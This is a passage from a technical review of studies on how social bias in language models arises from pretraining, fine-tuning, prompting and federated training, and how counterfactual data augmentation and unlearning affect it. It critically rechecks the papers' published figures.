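To compare the overall patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. They then grouped the models by starting model or by dataset, and calculated how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group, its score is

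$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and about 0 if they overlap so much that the grouping means little. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores for individual scenarios, and again with six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | Individual scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral models |
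|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by starting model fitted better every time. A clustering program, given the scenario scores of the OLMo and T5 models but not their origins, sorted them into two groups that matched the starting models with only two exceptions.

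Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come primarily from pretraining. Pretraining does seem to matter more than the fine-tuning dataset, but the silhouette score for grouping models by pretrained model is low, at 0.104. Models fine-tuned from different pretrained models were only about 12% further apart than models fine-tuned from the same one. The corresponding difference for fine-tuning datasets was about 4%.

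A rough calculation from the published scores attributes about 20% of the variation among the 12 models to the starting model, 13% to the dataset, and 11% to differences in how a dataset affected OLMo and T5. The remaining 56%, the largest share, is variation between seeds. The starting model and the dataset would each account for about 7% by chance alone, so the starting model's real influence was perhaps twice the dataset's.

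OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here covers more than the pretraining text. The Llama 2 and Mistral models are closer in size, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would occur by chance one time in ten.

### What a new seed changed

The standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset, which is about as large as the smallest score the researchers count as a bias. Some scores varied far more. The three copies of T5 trained on Flan all got 51% on a test of general knowledge, but they scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group, so someone who had trained only the third copy would have reported a strong bias.

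Averages over many tests are steadier than single results. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports on Llama models fine-tuned on two datasets, with three seeds each. Averaged over 24 social groups, a measure of intrinsic bias changed by 0.270 with one dataset and −0.112 with the other. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024, so the datasets clearly had different effects. The comparison used only one starting model, so it cannot show whether changing the model would have mattered more than changing the dataset.

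In the exchange experiment, 11 of the 12 models had stereotyping scores indistinguishable from zero, and the other, a T5 model trained on Flan, scored −0.23. The result about pretraining is therefore based on other biases, and it might not hold for the treatment of women or Black patients.

### Changing the starting model's bias before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied social bias directly in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that a starting model's stereotypes carry over into the tasks it later learns. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked language model, on two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person held from an online biography without pronouns, using more than 400,000 biographies. The other was to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

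Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the starting model's word embeddings, applied a debiasing method at different strengths, or replaced the model with one that had no pre-training. For biographies, none of these changes affected the result much. However strongly the starting model had been debiased, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even without pre-training, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated with the original pattern at 0.93.

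They then used regression to compare the two possible sources of bias. In simplified form, for each occupation,

$$\log \frac{\text{recall for women}}{\text{recall for men}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, (\text{bias before fine-tuning}) + \beta_2 \, (\text{share of women in the data})$$

A 10% increase in the share of women in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% increase in the recall ratio. A reduction in the starting model's bias as large as the one debiasing had achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The starting model had more influence on the toxicity task than on this one, but it still explained less than the fine-tuning data did.

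Balancing the data also failed to remove the bias. When Steed and colleagues used equal numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The share of women is only a proxy for whatever the model learns from the text, and men and women in the same job may describe their work differently.

The toxicity task offers another explanation. Models tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, for instance with the word "gay". The researchers removed such words from the training comments and compared the resulting pattern of bias with that of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

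| Correlation with the original pattern | Group words kept | Group words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Model without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both sources. With pre-training, the model judged "gay" to be toxic even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Without pre-training, it could learn much of the same bias from the comments. If either source is enough, cleaning up just one will achieve little, and an experiment that changes only one may wrongly suggest that it is unimportant. (The model without pre-training was also much less accurate, at 67% instead of 94%, which may account for some of the change in the pattern.)

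Debiasing the starting model looked more promising in a newer study, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the models to predict income, employment or credit risk. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the debiased models had smaller gender gaps than models fine-tuned without debiasing.

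Most of the reductions were small, though. Debiasing had cut the models' original gender gap by 85% to 93%, but on the income and employment tasks the gap in equalized odds fell by only 4% to 11%. On the credit task, the gap between Llama's rates of positive predictions for men and women more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. The credit dataset is small, so this increase may be due to chance. The modest gains on the other two tasks fit the earlier finding that much of the bias returns with the fine-tuning data.

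### Bias before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that a starting model's bias does not matter. They studied prompting, in which the user adapts a model to a task with instructions or examples, without changing its weights.

Their main test used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which worker the pronoun refers to, and in half of the sentences the grammar allows either answer. For each of 40 occupations, the bias score is the difference between how often the model chooses that occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. The researchers first let the model continue the text, then asked it a multiple-choice question about the same sentences. Across the occupations, the two sets of scores had correlations of at least 0.94 for all four models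 they tested. (The published zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are identical in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.)

On BBQ questions about other characteristics, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. The gender correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when up to 100 examples were added to the prompt, even when all the examples contradicted the stereotypes.

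The correlation can be high even when the amount of bias changes. If prompting halved the score for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. Llama 3 70B comes close to this. Its average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked the question directly, but the correlation was still 0.94. Prompting can therefore make a model much fairer without changing which occupations it associates with men.

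The correlation also doesn't show that the bias came from that model. Most English text associates carpenters with men and nurses with women, so one model's original scores might also predict another model's scores after prompting. Comparing scores across models would show how much of the 0.94 reflects stereotypes all the models share.

### How far the results conflict

Prompting and fine-tuning can give different answers because only fine-tuning changes the weights. A prompted model still has all its original associations, and Sivakumar and colleagues tested them with the same sentences and the same measure before and after prompting, so one would expect strong correlations. Steed and colleagues trained their model on thousands of labelled examples, which could replace its earlier associations. They also used different measures before and after fine-tuning, and two measures can correlate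 weakly just because they capture different things.

Some fine-tuned models keep their original biases, so the method of adaptation does not fully explain bias in these models. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to summarise news, then tested them on biographies with the person's name replaced. When they changed a French athlete's name to Naoki Tsukahara, the summary gave his birthplace as Tokyo. These errors were more common for nationalities that the original model more readily guessed from a name, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Fine-tuning on other datasets made the errors rarer, but the same nationalities remained the worst affected.

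News summaries contain little that would change what a model associates with Japanese names, whereas 400,000 biographies labeled with occupations contain direct evidence about which jobs men and women hold. This difference could explain why the starting model's bias persisted in the first case and mattered less in the second, but no study here tested that explanation by varying how much the data reveal about a group.

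General instruction tuning also seems to leave the pattern of stereotypes largely intact. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models' occupation scores before and after tuning and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Yahia and colleagues disrupted how three models processed the word for a group, which weakened each model's preference for the stereotype. Internal values copied from the model before instruction tuning restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own values did.

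The overall level of bias can still change. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before, and after two further stages they were 3.14 times as high. The differences between occupations persisted. Word counts do not explain the shift, because female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, which had a different form for the model before fine-tuning because it could not yet follow instructions.

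Differences in the type of training and the measure therefore explain most of the conflict. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the starting model's pattern of bias when the new training data contain little information about the groups concerned, but detailed task data can introduce a bias of their own. The nurses' ratings used to train the triage model, like court decisions, resemble the biographies more than the news summaries. Such recorded decisions could therefore bias a model even if its developers had started from an unbiased one.

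## Adding biased or corrective examples to the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues swapped whole datasets, so the subject, style and answer format all changed at once. Other researchers have changed only part of the data, either adding biased examples to see how much of the bias a model learns or adding examples meant to counteract it.

### One biased data holder out of three

Hospitals and banks often cannot share their records. Federated learning lets several data holders train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each holder, who trains a copy on local records and sends back the changed weights. The server then combines the copies and starts the next round. The simplest way to combine them, called FedAvg, is to average the changes. If $\theta_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $\theta_{i,t}$ the copy that holder $i$ sends back, and $n_i$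 that holder's share of the $n$ examples, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} (\theta_{i,t} - \theta_t)$$

In federated learning, one party's biased records can affect the model that everyone uses. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that a few biased parties could pass their bias on to all the others through a small number of weights.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tested this with four language models and three data holders. Holders with clean data had general instructions from Alpaca, with answers by GPT-4. Holders with biased data had stereotyped answers from BiasDPO, a collection that pairs biased answers with unbiased ones. The researchers gave biased data to none, one, two or all three of the holders and averaged the results over three random seeds.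 These are the FedAvg results, as distances from the ideal CrowS-Pairs score of 50:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No biased data | 33% biased | 66% biased | 100% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

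All four models scored highest for bias when one of the three data holders was biased, so bias did not rise in proportion to the share of biased data. Llama 3 scored 21.06 in that case, while a proportional rise would have put it at about 18.9.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting examples confuse the model, but they did not test this. The scores at 33% and 66% differ by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the paper does not report how much scores varied between seeds. A safer conclusion is that the score rose by two or three points once one holder had biased data and then stayed roughly level.

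The two kinds of data also differ in subject matter, since the BiasDPO answers are about social groups while Alpaca covers many subjects. If the clean data had been BiasDPO's unbiased answers to the same questions, the comparison would have isolated the effect of the bias.

### The method of combining updates

The researchers also tried FedAdam, in which the server keeps a running average of past changes and adjusts the size of each weight's next change accordingly. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on single datasets with the same proportions of biased data. Averaged over the four models, the distances from 50 were:

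| Method | No biased data | 33% biased | 66% biased | 100% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| FedAdam | 14.7 | 18.4 | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that FedAdam lowered scores by up to 15% compared with FedAvg, but the largest reduction in their table is 21%, for Phi-3 when no holder had biased data. On average, FedAdam's scores were 2.0 points lower than FedAvg's with clean data and only 0.9 points lower with one biased holder. Adding that holder raised the average score by 3.7 points under FedAdam and 2.5 under FedAvg, so FedAdam lowered the scores without protecting the model from biased data. Some of the reduction could also reflect a loss of language ability, which the paper does not measure.

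The paper also says that mixing biased and clean examples within each holder's data raised bias by 5% to 7% compared with keeping them at separate holders. The published FedAdam scores contradict this. All eight CrowS-Pairs scores were lower with mixed data, by about 5% on average.

To reduce the effect of a biased data holder, the researchers tested each returned copy of the model for bias and gave the more biased copies less weight. With one biased holder, this lowered the CrowS-Pairs distances by 0.8 to 2.6 points. But the server set the weights using part of CrowS-Pairs, so the improvement may not carry over to other tests. For example, if a hospital's nurses underrate some children's urgency, the copy trained on its data might still show little bias on CrowS-Pairs and keep its full weight.

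### Smaller shares of biased data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biased biographies of people in six professions, then fine-tuned it on 3,600 examples, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were biased. At every share above zero, the model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men.

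The results for cultural bias depended on the task. Scores for detecting misogyny and similar content fell as the share of biased data grew. But on tasks less closely related to the bias, such as general hate speech detection, scores mostly improved when 10% or 20% of the data was biased. A developer who checked only those tasks could conclude that the biased examples were useful.

The largest disparities in hiring came from biographies with no deliberate bias. Li and colleagues had generated these without including gender cues in the instructions or balancing the numbers of men and women. A developer could therefore add bias unintentionally by using a model to generate more examples.

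### Adding a copy of each record

Counterfactual data augmentation is meant to reduce bias. The developer copies each training example, changes the person's demographic group, keeps the same answer and trains on both versions. A variant called counterfactual data substitution replaces some of the originals with their altered copies, so the dataset stays the same size.

*Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Arzaghi and colleagues, used this method for decisions about income, employment and credit. This is part of an income record and its copy:

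| Version | Input | Desired output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | workclass is Private. hours-per-week is 50. sex is Male. age is 31. | Yes, earns more than $50,000 |
| Copy | workclass is Private. hours-per-week is 50. sex is Female. age is 31. | Yes, earns more than $50,000 |

If the original also called this person a husband, the copy would have to say "wife". The researchers adjusted related details of this kind.

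In the bail example described earlier, suppose the court granted bail to 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. After copying, the dataset has 200 applicants in each group, 100 of whom received bail. A model that fits this data perfectly will give otherwise identical applicants a 50% chance of bail, whatever their group. But copying only averages the court's treatment of the two groups, so if 60% was the right rate for everyone, the model's rate is too low for both.

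Copying also leaves indirect signs of group membership in place. In the earlier example of nurses working through an interpreter, a copy that changes the family's language still has the short note and the low rating, so the model can still learn to associate short notes with low ratings.

### Copies of medical cases

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA, each with a question and four possible answers. They made male, female and gender-neutral versions of each case and added one of five ethnic labels, turning 858 cases into 12,750 variations. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a balanced set of 1,409 examples.

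The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each group and the versions that did not specify a gender or an ethnicity:

| Group | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Men | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between men and women shrank from 1.56 points to 1.00, which the researchers describe as successful mitigation of gender bias. But the model did worse on both the male and female versions than on the gender-neutral ones. The gap between the best and worst ethnic groups grew from 5.95 points to 7.92, and the model went from being most accurate for Black patients to being least accurate for them.

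All the test cases came from 96 originals, so one case accounts for about one percentage point of an ethnic group's accuracy. The 4.92-point change for Black patients is about five cases. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the copies, because Benkirane and colleagues did not fine-tune another model on the original cases alone.

They trained a separate version to write explanations and measured how strongly its wording leaned towards one gender. For female patients, the score fell from 3.02 on the feminine side to 0.13. Ordinary pronouns also affect the score, with "she is sick" scoring 0.22 and "he is sick" scoring −0.14. The drop could therefore mean that the model relied less on stereotypes or just that it wrote "the patient" more often. The score for ophthalmology moved closer to zero, from 1.38 to 0.33, while cardiology's moved further away, from −1.24 to −1.94.

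### Combining copies with unlearning

*Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* combined copies with unlearning, a debiasing step before fine-tuning that makes a model's answers about women and men more similar. In the paper's 2025 version, unlearning reduced the gap between Phi-3's probabilities for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers by 94.9%.

The method needs a term that penalises any difference between the two probabilities, as the later version explains. Arzaghi and colleagues found that without this term, the share of probability Gemma gave the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to zero, reversing the bias. The published results do not show whether copies of the decision records also changed these associations.

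The results for decisions are averages across three models fine-tuned with LoRA. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences between men and women in the rates of correct and mistaken "yes" decisions.

| Task | Measure | No correction | Copies | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Gap | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.260 |
| Employment | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
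| Income | Gap | 0.338 | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.287 |
| Income | Accuracy | 82.5% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Credit | Gap | 0.188 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| Credit | Accuracy | 67.5% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.3% |

Combining the methods gave the smallest gap for employment and income, but the gains were modest. The 2025 version highlights an 82% reduction in Llama's demographic parity gap on the employment task, from 0.080 with copies alone to 0.014 with both methods. In that test, the researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. When they fine-tuned Llama itself, the gap was 0.051 without correction and 0.050 with both methods.

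Nearly all of the benefit of copies on the income task came from Phi-3, whose gap fell from 0.399 to 0.305 and whose accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.4%. Adding the copies doubled the training set, so Phi-3 may have improved only because it had more training. The researchers did not run a control with random duplicates. Gemma's income results with and without copies are identical on all four published measures, which may be a transcription error.

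Even with the copies, the models predicted a high income for men about 31 percentage points more often than for women, down from 32 without them. This is unsurprising because the men's and women's records still differ in hours worked and occupation.

The credit results are the least informative. About 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be about 70% accurate, better than the fine-tuned models' average. When the researchers used embeddings instead, copies reduced Llama's demographic parity gap from 0.079 to 0.012, but its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 70.5%. Llama may have narrowed the gap mainly by approving nearly everyone.

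### Where copying teaches something false

Copying a case and changing the patient's group assumes that the right answer stays the same. This is false for a case of prostate cancer if the copy changes the patient from a man to a woman. Benkirane and colleagues left out cases involving pregnancy or women's health for this reason. The model therefore had no fine-tuning examples of these conditions, which could make it less useful to women.

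Differences linked to ancestry are harder to filter out because the disease can occur in every group. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inherited blood disease affects 8 of 100 patients with one ancestry and 2 of 100 with another, all with the same symptoms. Copying every record with the ancestry swapped produces 200 patients in each group, 10 of whom have the disease. The model will learn a risk of 5% for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The same arithmetic equalised the bail decisions, because copying removes a difference between groups whether it reflects prejudice or a medical fact.

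In some legal cases, the verdict depends on group membership. A man may break US law by failing to register for the draft, but a copy of his case that changes him to a woman and keeps the verdict misstates the law. In a sex discrimination case, a woman may complain that her employer pays men more for the same work. If the copy changes only her sex, it describes a man complaining that other men earn more, and the original verdict no longer makes sense. Changing everyone's sex could preserve the claim, unless the claim depends on pregnancy or on a law that protects only women.

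Wang and colleagues warn that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when groups should be treated differently. Adding copies of examples with the group changed could have this effect, because each pair trains the model to ignore the group. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* found that models already tend to treat groups equally by default, and the copies might strengthen this tendency.

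A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by sorting the examples first. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the answer should stay the same, should change or could reasonably do either. When they trained on all three kinds, they applied their correction only to pairs whose answers should stay the same, and the quality of answers that should change did not suffer. They acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements. For hospital or court records, a doctor or lawyer would have to make those judgements.

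### Comparing the remedies

Adding copies has the strongest experimental support of the four main remedies, but mostly for gender and in small models. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, reversed sentences reduced stereotypes more than random duplicates did. However, swapping words can produce unnatural text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on copies of news commentary and measured the effect with StereoSet. BERT's stereotype score fell only from 59.95 to 58.55, while its language-modelling score fell from 79.87 to 68.41.

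They then used a larger model to rewrite the copies with more context and discarded the 30% whose meaning was most uncertain, as measured with BERT. This recovered most of the lost language ability (78.67) and lowered the stereotype score further, to 57.75. But after further fine-tuning on practical tasks, the rewritten copies generally reduced bias about as much as the plain ones. Rewriting medical or legal text this way could introduce factual errors, so someone would need to check the results.

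Removing only some of the biased examples may not help. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, going from three holders of biased data to one did not lower the average FedAvg score, which fell only when all the biased data was replaced. Li and colleagues masked words for groups instead of deleting whole examples, and their results varied between tasks.

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. The resulting model treated groups evenly but was not very helpful. Reinforcement learning then made it more helpful but brought bias back, partly because the program that scored its answers gave the same answer a higher score when the request mentioned a white person or a man. Removing mentions of people from one stage of training therefore does not keep bias out of later stages. Demir and colleagues did not train a comparison model on prompts about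 people, so the even treatment may have had another cause. This approach also would not work for patient records, which are all about people.

There is little recent evidence on rebalancing groups, for example by including equal numbers of male and female patients. Li and colleagues' results with unbalanced biographies suggest that imbalance can matter, but the biographies were synthetic and the researchers did not compare them with a balanced version of the same set. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rebalanced real medical or legal records and measured the effect on how a language model treats different groups. In an older experiment, Steed and colleagues found that including equal numbers of men and women in each occupation barely changed the pattern of bias. Group DRO, which changes the training method instead of the records, had mixed results on court cases.

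There is even less evidence that mixing in general data reduces bias. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the Alpaca examples did not cancel out the biased ones, even when two of the three holders had only Alpaca data. That experiment used only general text, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the share of general data in a medical or legal training set and test for demographic bias. Jang and colleagues found that such a mixture improved performance on legal tasks, so a developer may still have good reason to use it.
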